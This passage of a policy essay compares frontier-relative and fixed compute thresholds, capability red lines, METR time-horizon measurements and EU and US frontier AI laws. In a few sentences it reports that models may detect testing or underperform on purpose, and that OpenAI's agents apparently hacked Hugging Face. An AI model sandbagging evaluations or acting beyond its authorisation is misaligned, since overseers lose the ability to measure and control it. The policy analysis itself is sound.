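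Only the compute reading can be applied before training, and it would have allowed DeepSeek's training run. The readings that counted against the model could have been applied only after the run, too late to prevent it.

### Definitions that move with the leaders

A rule can use a frontier-relative definition instead of naming a model, so that its limit moves as the best or largest models change. Kumar and Manning call the compute version a "frontier-connected threshold". In their example, a regulator records the training compute of the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period. Any model trained in that period with at least a tenth of that compute must meet reporting requirements. If the largest model took 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^25 FLOP.

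The frontier can also be defined by performance. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. They would start with basic audits for all such systems and soon require the companies closest to the lead to undergo more thorough ones. Bommasani and colleagues define frontier models as the most capable foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many purposes) and name eight examples from March 2025.

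The compute and performance versions cover different models. DeepSeek-V3 scored about as well as GPT-4o on many tests, but it took about a twelfth of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Kumar and Manning use as the figure for GPT-4o, so it would have fallen just outside a factor-of-ten rule. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, one of the eight examples from March 2025, is even further from the largest runs. It has 32 billion parameters, and Alibaba said it trained the underlying family of models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. By April 2025, two public models had passed 10^26 FLOP.

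A rule could also cover a fixed number of models, such as the five best. The regulator would know how many models to expect, but a company could release five slightly different versions of its best model and fill all five places, leaving its closest rival uncovered. Counting companies instead of models would fix this, but the sixth-ranked company would be exempt however dangerous its model was.

The EU's AI Act uses both a definition that changes as the frontier advances and a numerical compute threshold. A general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to meet this test, but its provider can try to rebut the presumption. Read literally, the test excludes a model that is slightly behind the most advanced ones. As those improve, providers of more models above 10^25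 FLOP could plausibly argue that theirs fall short. The Act also lets the Commission amend the threshold to reflect the state of the art.

### How many models each kind of line would cover

Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models would fall under fixed and relative compute thresholds through 2028. They fitted their projections to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. They left out 2024 because the database was probably incomplete for that year.

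They start with the total compute used for AI, which they assume grows about 4.1-fold a year. This figure averages a 3.4-fold forecast with the 6.3-fold growth in their historical data, giving the forecast three times the weight. They then assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. In the historical data, each tenfold size range of models received about ten times as much compute in total as the range below it, so roughly 90% of training compute goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They draw the largest run's share of the year's training compute from a range of about 5% to 50%, then add models of different sizes until the compute runs out. They repeat the simulation 1,000 times.

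The median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 the median is 81. The relative threshold covers a median of only 14 to 16 models a year. These figures are not directly comparable, however, because the fixed-threshold forecasts are running totals and the relative ones count only each year's new releases. Subtracting each year's median total from the next gives a fairer comparison:

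| Median forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10^25 FLOP at year's end | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| New models above 10^25 FLOP, approximate | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

By 2028 the fixed threshold covers about three times as many new models as the relative one, rather than eleven times as many. That is still a large difference for a regulator that has to read a safety report on each model.

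The steady count under the relative threshold follows largely from the assumptions. Suppose that the models within a factor of ten of the largest are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Their average size is then about 39% of the largest. If the largest run takes a share s of the year's training compute, and this group takes 90%, the number of models in the group is roughly

N ≈ 0.9 / (0.39 × s)

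Total compute doesn't appear in the formula, so its growth can't change the count, N. The count is stable only if the largest run's share, s, is stable. With s at 16%, near the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, N is about 14. If s fell to 10%, as it did in 2024, N would be about 23, and at the 46% that GPT-3 took in 2020, it would be 5. In the historical data, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

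Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their 90% intervals. This is limited evidence because the method was partly built from data for those years. Later releases are a better test. Their median forecast for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI found 24. By mid-April 2025, Epoch AI had counted 30, including six from the previous two months. At that rate, the count would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, above the median forecast of 45 but below the upper limit of 64. Their median forecast of 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 is also fairly close to Epoch AI's projection of about 30, though agreement between two projections is weaker evidence than a match with an actual count.

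All these totals depend on compute estimates that companies often don't confirm. The database also leaves out obscure models, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high, especially for models far behind the leaders.

### Aging lines and moving lines

A limit set at GPT-4 would have stopped only a few companies in 2023. Less than two years later, DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4 on many tests, and DeepSeek estimated that renting the chips to train it cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. A performance limit at GPT-4's level would now restrict many companies and university groups that the letter's signatories probably weren't thinking of. If systems at that level are safe and only stronger ones are dangerous, the rule has reason to cover more organizations now that more can build the stronger ones. But if GPT-4 was just a convenient name for the frontier, the rule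 no longer serves its purpose.

Keeping an old limit also means forgoing more benefits as time passes. Tegmark argued in 2023 that refining the existing generation of models could deliver nearly all the benefits people had thought of. Later models' gains in science and mathematics make this harder to believe, although some came from better training methods rather than larger training runs.

A limit defined relative to the frontier covers the leading models and stops covering older ones as the frontier advances. Suppose the largest training run is 10^25 FLOP and a rule covers every model trained with more than a tenth of that. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP can give useful help with biological weapons, so the rule requires its developer to guard it. Then another company completes a run of 10^26 FLOP, which raises the threshold to 10^25. A new model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP is no longer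 covered, even if it can give the same help with biological weapons.

Kumar and Manning accept that the choice depends partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute capability or from its position relative to the frontier. For biological weapons, absolute capability seems to matter more. For cyberattacks, relative position may matter too, since defenders with better models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers with older models exploit them. New and unexpected abilities also tend to appear first at the frontier, which is a good reason to concentrate evaluations there but a much weaker reason to stop guarding older models.

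Moving lines are also hard to apply in practice. A company can't know whether it is within a factor of ten of the largest run unless it knows how large that run was, and the leading company may treat the figure as a trade secret. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish only the resulting line, but if the line is defined as exactly a tenth of the largest run, anyone can calculate the size of that run. Rounding the published figure would make that calculation less precise.

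The leading company can also raise the threshold above its competitors' models and its own earlier ones by training a very large model. The largest training run doesn't always produce the best model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier and less capable GPT-4.5, so OpenAI could still have trained GPT-5 under a cap that forbade anything larger than the largest existing run. If the cap is tied to the best existing system, a company that breaks the rule raises the limit for everyone else, unless the rule excludes illegal models from the comparison.

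### Ratchets, reference models and updates

One remedy is a ratchet, which lets a line move in only one direction. The simplest kind keeps a model under the rule once it has been covered, even after the leading models pull further ahead. The median forecasts add up to about 60 models coming under a factor-of-ten rule from 2025 through 2028, compared with about 142 new models above a fixed line of 10^25 FLOP. But this kind of ratchet leaves the gap in the biological weapons example, where the later model had never been covered. Closing that gap would require the rule to cover any new model as strong as one already covered. The line could then only fall, and the regulator would face the same growing list of covered models that makes fixed thresholds hard to manage.

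Using a public reference model would address the problems of secrecy and shifting names. The regulator would choose one dated model, keep a permanent copy, and run it and each new system through the same tests under the same conditions. DeepSeek-V3 would suit this better than GPT-4, because anyone can download its parameters and repeat the tests. The rule would still need a margin for chance differences and a way to combine the results, and developers could train for any test whose questions were public. A system can't be tested before it is trained, so a regulator would probably also need a compute limit for that stage.

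Periodic updates are the most common answer. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to make it possible to change the metric as well as the number, which matters if compute becomes a worse guide to ability. Updates can come late, though, as the calls to revise the EU's threshold suggest. Frequent changes also burden companies that plan training runs months ahead, so a fixed timetable, such as Kumar and Manning's three-month periods, may be easier to plan around than updates at any time.

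### The California lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's own best system on that date, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They separately asked the court to stop the companies from letting AI systems autonomously carry out or direct research into more capable ones. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, which had wanted a more measured approach than the Sanders and Casar bill.

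The case rests on California's unfair competition law. The plaintiffs argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems, and that they themselves have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They also call the conduct a public nuisance. No court had ruled on the claims by November 13, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but thinks the plaintiffs will find it much harder to show that the law lets a court suspend a whole category of development.

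The proposed order would give each company a different limit. If one defendant's best system were far ahead of another's, the weaker company couldn't build something its rival was already selling. This would freeze the ranking among the five. A shared limit at the leader's level would avoid that, but it would let the other four catch up, increasing the number of companies with the most dangerous systems. Developers outside the lawsuit could continue under either version.

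A court would also have to decide whether a company's "most capable system" includes models that only its staff use. If it does, the company with the strongest unreleased model gets the highest limit, and the court would need a confidential inventory to know what that limit is. If only released systems count, a company might have to abandon a model it had already trained. An order that limits systems rather than models could also cover improvements made without new training, since better software tools can make an unchanged model more capable. A judge would need to know which tests count before holding a company in contempt over an update that raised its scores on some of them.

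Florida has asked for a different restriction in its own case against OpenAI. In September its attorney general asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, Bot Mutiny reports. The motion was still pending in mid-November. A court could tell whether a model is new much more easily than whether it is more capable, but the order would also cover small models that pose little danger.

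## Red lines drawn at dangerous abilities

People who want to stop ever-stronger models usually have particular dangers in mind, such as a chatbot that can talk an amateur through making a biological weapon. A capability red line forbids a specific dangerous ability, so it applies only to models that have that ability, whatever their size. Nobody has to decide which of two models is more powerful. The term can mislead because campaigners and diplomats also use "red line" for limits on how a system behaves and on what people do with it.

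### Abilities, behaviors and uses

In hacking, for example, a limit on ability forbids a model that could break into a power company's network, even if it never tries. A limit on behavior forbids the model from breaking in, whoever asks. A limit on use forbids people from directing it at networks they have no permission to enter. A model that has the skill but refuses every request violates only the limit on ability. If a security firm runs a model with this skill on a consenting client's network, the firm complies with the limit on use, but the model still violates the limit on ability.

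The difference between ability and behavior matters mainly because of refusals. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the model's parameters can train it to stop refusing. Refusals are therefore weak protection for a model that people can download or that a spy might steal. Limits on behavior are more useful for agents that cause harm nobody asked for. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), Stuart Russell and eight co-authors give the example of an agent that spies through webcams to help fulfill a legitimate request. They expect penalties after the fact to govern misuse by people, whereas rules on a system's own behavior could also include design requirements that apply in advance.

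Two prominent lists of red lines mix these targets. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came out of a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025 and has more than 300 prominent signatories. The campaign, run by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It offers ten examples but endorses no particular line.

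| Target | IDAIS | Global Call examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | copying or improving itself without human approval and help; seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own; misleading designers or regulators about these risks; substantial help with weapons of mass destruction | copying or greatly improving itself without authorization; help with weapons of mass destruction; hacking that can disrupt critical infrastructure |
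| Behavior | acting to gain undue power | none |
| Use | none | nuclear launch decisions; killing without human control; mass surveillance and social scoring; posing as a human; abuse and manipulation of children; mass manipulation by superhuman persuasion |
| Missing control | none | systems that people cannot shut down at once |

Sorting these examples is partly a matter of judgment. The Global Call lists four of them as "behaviors", but it describes behaviors as what systems *can* do, and each of the four prohibits developers from building, deploying or releasing a system with some property. The persuasion example combines an ability with a use, since it covers only systems that persuade better than human experts and are used to manipulate large populations.

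Self-replication is also an awkward red line because an agent's ability to copy itself without approval depends on both its skill and whether it can access its own parameters and rent a server to run them on. A developer could comply with the red line by improving security, without changing the model. That would count as gaming only if the security was likely to fail.

### One ability, from threat to decision

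Russell and his co-authors want a red line to be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere. They concede that a red line against helping with weapons of mass destruction is not clear enough, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. AI companies deal with this by deciding in advance which users they mean. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes the usual procedure, and its recurring example is help for a novice making a biological weapon.

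The procedure begins with a threat model, an account of who might do the harm, by what route, and what stops them today. For a novice, the obstacle might be hands-on laboratory skill. If so, a model that can coach someone through failed experiments adds much more danger than one that recites textbook biology. The later steps depend on this guess, so if experts pick the wrong obstacle, the company will test for the wrong skill.

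The company then defines a threshold. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 set it at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and deploy these weapons. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 set it at meaningful help that enables a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat, measured against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 covered models that help actors with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale.

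These wordings can give different results for the same model. Suppose a model doubles a novice's chance of success from one in a million to two in a million. That could count as significant help, but it adds almost no expected harm unless a great many people try.

OpenAI's fixed comparison date of 2021 helps reveal increases in risk that build up over several models. If a company instead compares each new model with whatever is already public, the comparison includes its own previous model. Five generations that each raise a novice's chances of success by 30% would together raise them 3.7-fold (1.3^5 ≈ 3.7), though no single release would look alarming.

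Testing starts with the easiest checks. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, the company checks whether the new model does worse on biology benchmarks than an older one it has already judged safe. If the new model does as well or better, the company tests the suspected obstacles to an attack one by one. If none of them would stop an attacker, the company can simulate a large part of the attack and see how far people get with the model's help.

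A low score is little evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability unless the testers have tried hard to get a high one. They check whether refusals caused the low score, show the model worked examples, let it reason at length and repeat the questions in different words. They also check that the questions haven't leaked into the training data, which would push scores up.

The most direct evidence comes from trials in which some people get the model and others don't. In one trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged about 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged about 63%, roughly 2.5 times as high.

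Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. In the summer of 2025 the research organization Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together model work with viruses. About 5.2% of those with AI models finished the core series, against 6.6% of those with only the internet. These percentages amount to about four people and five people, so they offer little reassurance. When the researchers pooled the results of the individual tasks, their best estimate was that models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with models lowering novices' success rate on a typical task by about a quarter or more than doubling it. It also tested models from mid-2025, and companies had released stronger ones by the time the results appeared.

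Finally, the company decides what to do. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the biological threshold, but released it with filters against weapons-related conversations and tighter security around the parameters. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having crossed the company's own threshold, although it lacked definitive evidence, and released it with extra safeguards.

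### When a crossed line stops development

Most company thresholds impose a duty to add protection once a model has a dangerous ability. This is a reasonable design if the protection works, since a well-guarded model can still help a vaccine researcher. Under the IDAIS statement, by contrast, no system should have certain abilities at all.

Some frameworks go further at higher levels of ability. The Global Call cites an OpenAI clause on models with a critical level of hacking ability, under which the company would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. This is still a conditional pause, and the company itself writes the standards that end it. Taken literally, the clause lets work resume once the company has specified the safeguards and standards, even if they are not yet in place.

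A company can also abandon its own threshold, so outsiders can't treat it as a fixed limit. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to hold a model back unless it could put adequate safeguards in place. It argued that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. That may well be true, and it is the best argument for putting such thresholds into law or a treaty.

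### METR's time horizons

Outside biology, the best-known measurements come from METR. Its time horizon expresses ability in terms of human working time. METR has skilled people complete a set of mostly software tasks, records how long each one takes, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. In a common form of the curve,

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance that the system succeeds, t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. With β = 1, a system with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed on 75% of nine-hour tasks, half of 27-hour tasks and a quarter of 81-hour tasks.

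Public models have now reached that level. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them. These results bear on red lines for hacking and automated research but provide very little evidence about biology.

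A regulator who wanted to draw a line at 40 hours would need to know how accurate the measured time horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 27 hours could then be anything from 12 to 62 hours, a range that includes the 40-hour line. But at the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in only about four months, so the error affects when a model crosses the line more than whether one eventually does.

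The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how the two are related. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

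### Running out of tests

One problem is that models improve faster than testers can write hard tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. Weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 solved more than 80% of the tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. When a model solves nearly every task, too few failures remain to show where its ability ends.

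Longer tasks help, but they are expensive. Timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of paid work and could easily cost over a million dollars. Models might solve the new tasks before the specialists finished.

Some of the most important work also can't be checked against a known answer. In one of the open-ended tasks in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The researchers considered none of the designs useful, though they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier. Such scores depend on who is judging, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

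This could bias a red line in either direction. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the tasks are tidier than most real jobs and that AI agents do worse on messy ones. An attacker's job is messy too, so a long horizon may overstate the danger. But the horizon is set at a 50% success rate, and a hacker who can easily retry may need a much lower rate, so it could also understate the danger.

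### Why absence is harder to show than presence

One success is enough to prove that a model has an ability, but failures can only make its absence more likely.

It is statistically difficult to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model fails a dangerous task 50 times out of 50, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. Even at a rate of 1%, the chance would be 63% (1 − 0.99^100). To lower the upper limit to 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row, which is feasible for an automated hacking test but not for a laboratory trial with human volunteers.

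That calculation also assumes that the testers used the model as skillfully as any later attacker would. Models may detect that they are being tested, or perform below their real ability during tests.

In February 2026, Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that a model had crossed one of the capability thresholds in its policy. The threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Earlier models had scored low enough to rule this out, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests. Anthropic relied instead on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who said the model couldn't do the job, and the company didn't apply the stricter protections. The researchers probably knew the job better than anyone else, but they worked for the company whose product was under review, and outsiders have no good way to check their opinions.

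### Margins, early warnings and the burden of proof

Defenders of capability red lines accept most of this but answer that a rule doesn't need to detect the exact moment of danger, because a regulator can set the line well below the level it fears. The margin it needs depends on how fast ability grows. If tests are six months apart and horizons double every 3.6 months, ability roughly triples between tests (2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2). Allowing for measurement error of a factor of 2.3 as well, the margin has to be about sevenfold. Someone who thought a horizon of 100 hours dangerous would have to act at about 14 hours, which public models have already passed. A margin large enough to be safe will therefore also restrict models that are probably harmless, and the main way to reduce the margin is to test more often.

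Early-warning tests help developers decide where to look for dangerous abilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a company can track during training how well a model predicts scientific text, long before anyone can run a proper trial. A sudden improvement on specialist biology text would be a reason to stop and test. This signal is less useful for abilities that appear in post-training, or only when someone connects the model to other software. The Forum also notes that a new skill, such as operating a computer, may need separate testing even in a model that looks weaker on traditional benchmarks.

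The most demanding reply shifts the burden of proof to developers. Under the IDAIS statement, they would have to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the lines, for instance through rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Russell and his co-authors similarly suggest requiring a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe for a particular purpose, as in aviation and nuclear power. Under such a rule, uncertainty counts against release. If a model had become too capable for its tests to be informative, as Claude Opus 4.6 had, its developer would need better evidence than a staff survey before releasing it.

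Requiring proof that a model lacks a dangerous ability changes who bears the consequences of missing evidence, but it doesn't produce that evidence. If nobody can show that a frontier model lacks the ability, a strict burden of proof becomes a ban on frontier models in general, and the red line loses the precision that made it attractive. Under a looser burden, someone must decide how much evidence is enough. If the developer decides, the easiest way to comply is to test less thoroughly. The usual remedy is to have outside evaluators carry out checks inside the company.

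### What governments have endorsed

By early December 2026, governments had not met the Global Call's goal. No international agreement sets operational red lines for AI in general, let alone enforces them robustly. The campaign also described smaller steps for the end of the year, such as a joint ministerial statement that would open negotiations on a binding treaty.

The closest thing to such a statement is the Paris Call, which French President Emmanuel Macron brokered on November 9. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments, including France, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted six countries and ten companies a day after the meeting, so the list may have changed. Neither list includes the United States, China,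 Google or Meta.

The signatories name the familiar dangers of hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They promise a common framework for evaluating models, a shared public repository that could hold test methods and results, and systems for sharing warnings about serious incidents. Developers commit to mechanisms to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. They also acknowledge that people may strip safeguards from downloadable models.

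The declaration does not set a level of ability at which a developer must stop or even add safeguards, and it does not open treaty negotiations. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, one of the two organizations behind the Global Call, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. Developers support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them wide discretion. Still, the common evaluation framework could eventually make results from different laboratories comparable, which is necessary before governments can agree on a limit.

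An earlier appeal, made in September by leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission, asked for more. It called for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Mandatory tests would produce the measurements a red line needs, but someone would still have to choose the level that counts as crossing it.

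Britain wants to continue the work through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported the plan after the Paris meeting, and on November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham named it the Manchester Compact. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and he warned that systems may soon improve themselves without human direction.

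That warning concerns the same danger as the first entry in the IDAIS statement, but the proposal turns it into a principle rather than a limit. Two governments could both endorse human control and still disagree about whether humans control a laboratory where AI agents run most of the experiments. To settle the disagreement, the compact would have to state how much of the research an AI system may do and which decisions a person must make.

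## Legal duties triggered by training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from its own plans, whereas testing for a dangerous ability requires a trained model and can produce disputed results. Legislators have mostly used training compute to decide which frontier models their rules cover. The rules they have adopted attach duties to large training runs but don't forbid any. Compute caps exist only in bills and draft treaties, so a company could train a model with 10^28 operations in Paris or San Francisco without breaking one.

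| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | in force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | report training plans, security measures and test results to the government | revoked in January 2025 |
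| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | publish a report on each model; larger companies also publish a safety framework | in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations; $500 million in revenue | publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | enacted; duties start in January 2027 |

### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In its guidelines, the Commission expects providers to estimate the total before starting the main pretraining run, so it can receive a notice months before there is a model to test.

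With the notice, the provider can argue that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission rejects these arguments, all the duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. To decide, it considers benchmark results, the size and quality of the training data, the number of users and other criteria. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

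Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That power is the closest these rules come to a prohibition, since crossing 10^25 FLOP doesn't by itself keep a model off the market. Its effect depends on how the Commission enforces the Act.

### The American rules

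President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, told companies to report to the federal government if they were training or planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that a second threshold covered clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with fast networking. At 40% of peak speed, such a cluster would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, so the two thresholds roughly matched.

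According to Epoch AI's data, no known model had passed 10^26 training operations when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. EvolutionaryScale's protein-design model, ESM3, did pass the lower threshold for biology models. It took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times that threshold.

California nearly adopted a stricter law, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still uses a threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the ban. In findings reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller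 companies or behind the frontier may later pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold, according to National Law Review. These developers must publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law sets no standard for the framework. It only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage such risks, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a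 developer above the $500 million mark.

A model above the threshold can also misbehave without triggering a duty to report it. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's definition of an incident is a more likely reason than its compute threshold. Loss of control over a frontier model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, though some forms of deception by a model count without either.

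New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on deploying frontier models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and aligned most of the law with California's. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

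The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy by having companies design their own risk management and disclose it. California may be ready to go further, though its proposals are still only recommendations. In November 2026 a state report called for mandatory standards, emergency shutdown powers and the authority to cap recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

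### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mostly on practical grounds. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so it can prepare for its duties in time. The threshold is a number, which leaves less room for dispute than a word like "dangerous". Outsiders can in principle check a developer's compute figure against chip purchases and cloud bills. Large training runs are expensive, so the threshold spares small developers without a separate exemption.

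An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. At a rental price of $2 an hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million, so a university group is unlikely to reach either threshold by accident. Fixed thresholds protect such groups less each year, though, as chips get cheaper.

California's law also favors defining covered developers by training compute. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law) requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change who is covered, aiming for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. A threshold based on a model's abilities would do badly on all three criteria. A compute threshold is simple and can be applied early, but outside verification is still mostly theoretical. Ansari notes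 that the European and American thresholds relied on figures that companies reported themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker calls the thresholds "shortsighted" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, post-training, tools and extra computation at inference can make a model more capable with little or no increase in its measured training compute.

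In one example, Hooker compares Falcon 180B, from 2023, with the much smaller Llama 3 8B, which outperformed it a year later. By the formula C = 6ND, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP (180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens) and training Llama took about 7.2 × 10^23 (8 billion and 15 trillion), less than a fifth as much. The example shows that ranking two models by compute can give the wrong order when they are a year apart. It doesn't show that a threshold missed a dangerous model, because both models were well below every general threshold.

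Hooker also objects that governments gave little justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26, and that one number cannot suit every type of model. A biology model can be worrying at a size that would be trivial for a chatbot. The revoked US order partly addressed this with a separate biological threshold, but neither the EU nor California has one. Hooker prefers thresholds that change as models change, combined with a broader index of risk.

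How much it matters if a model is misclassified depends on what the threshold is for. If the threshold only selects models for a closer look, wrongly including a harmless model is tolerable, but missing a dangerous one is worse because nobody may examine it. The EU can correct such an omission by designating the model, whereas California's legislature would have to change the law.

### How fast efficiency erodes a threshold

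*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts scores from many benchmarks on a common scale to compare models from different years, and estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two, which is far below even the EU's threshold.

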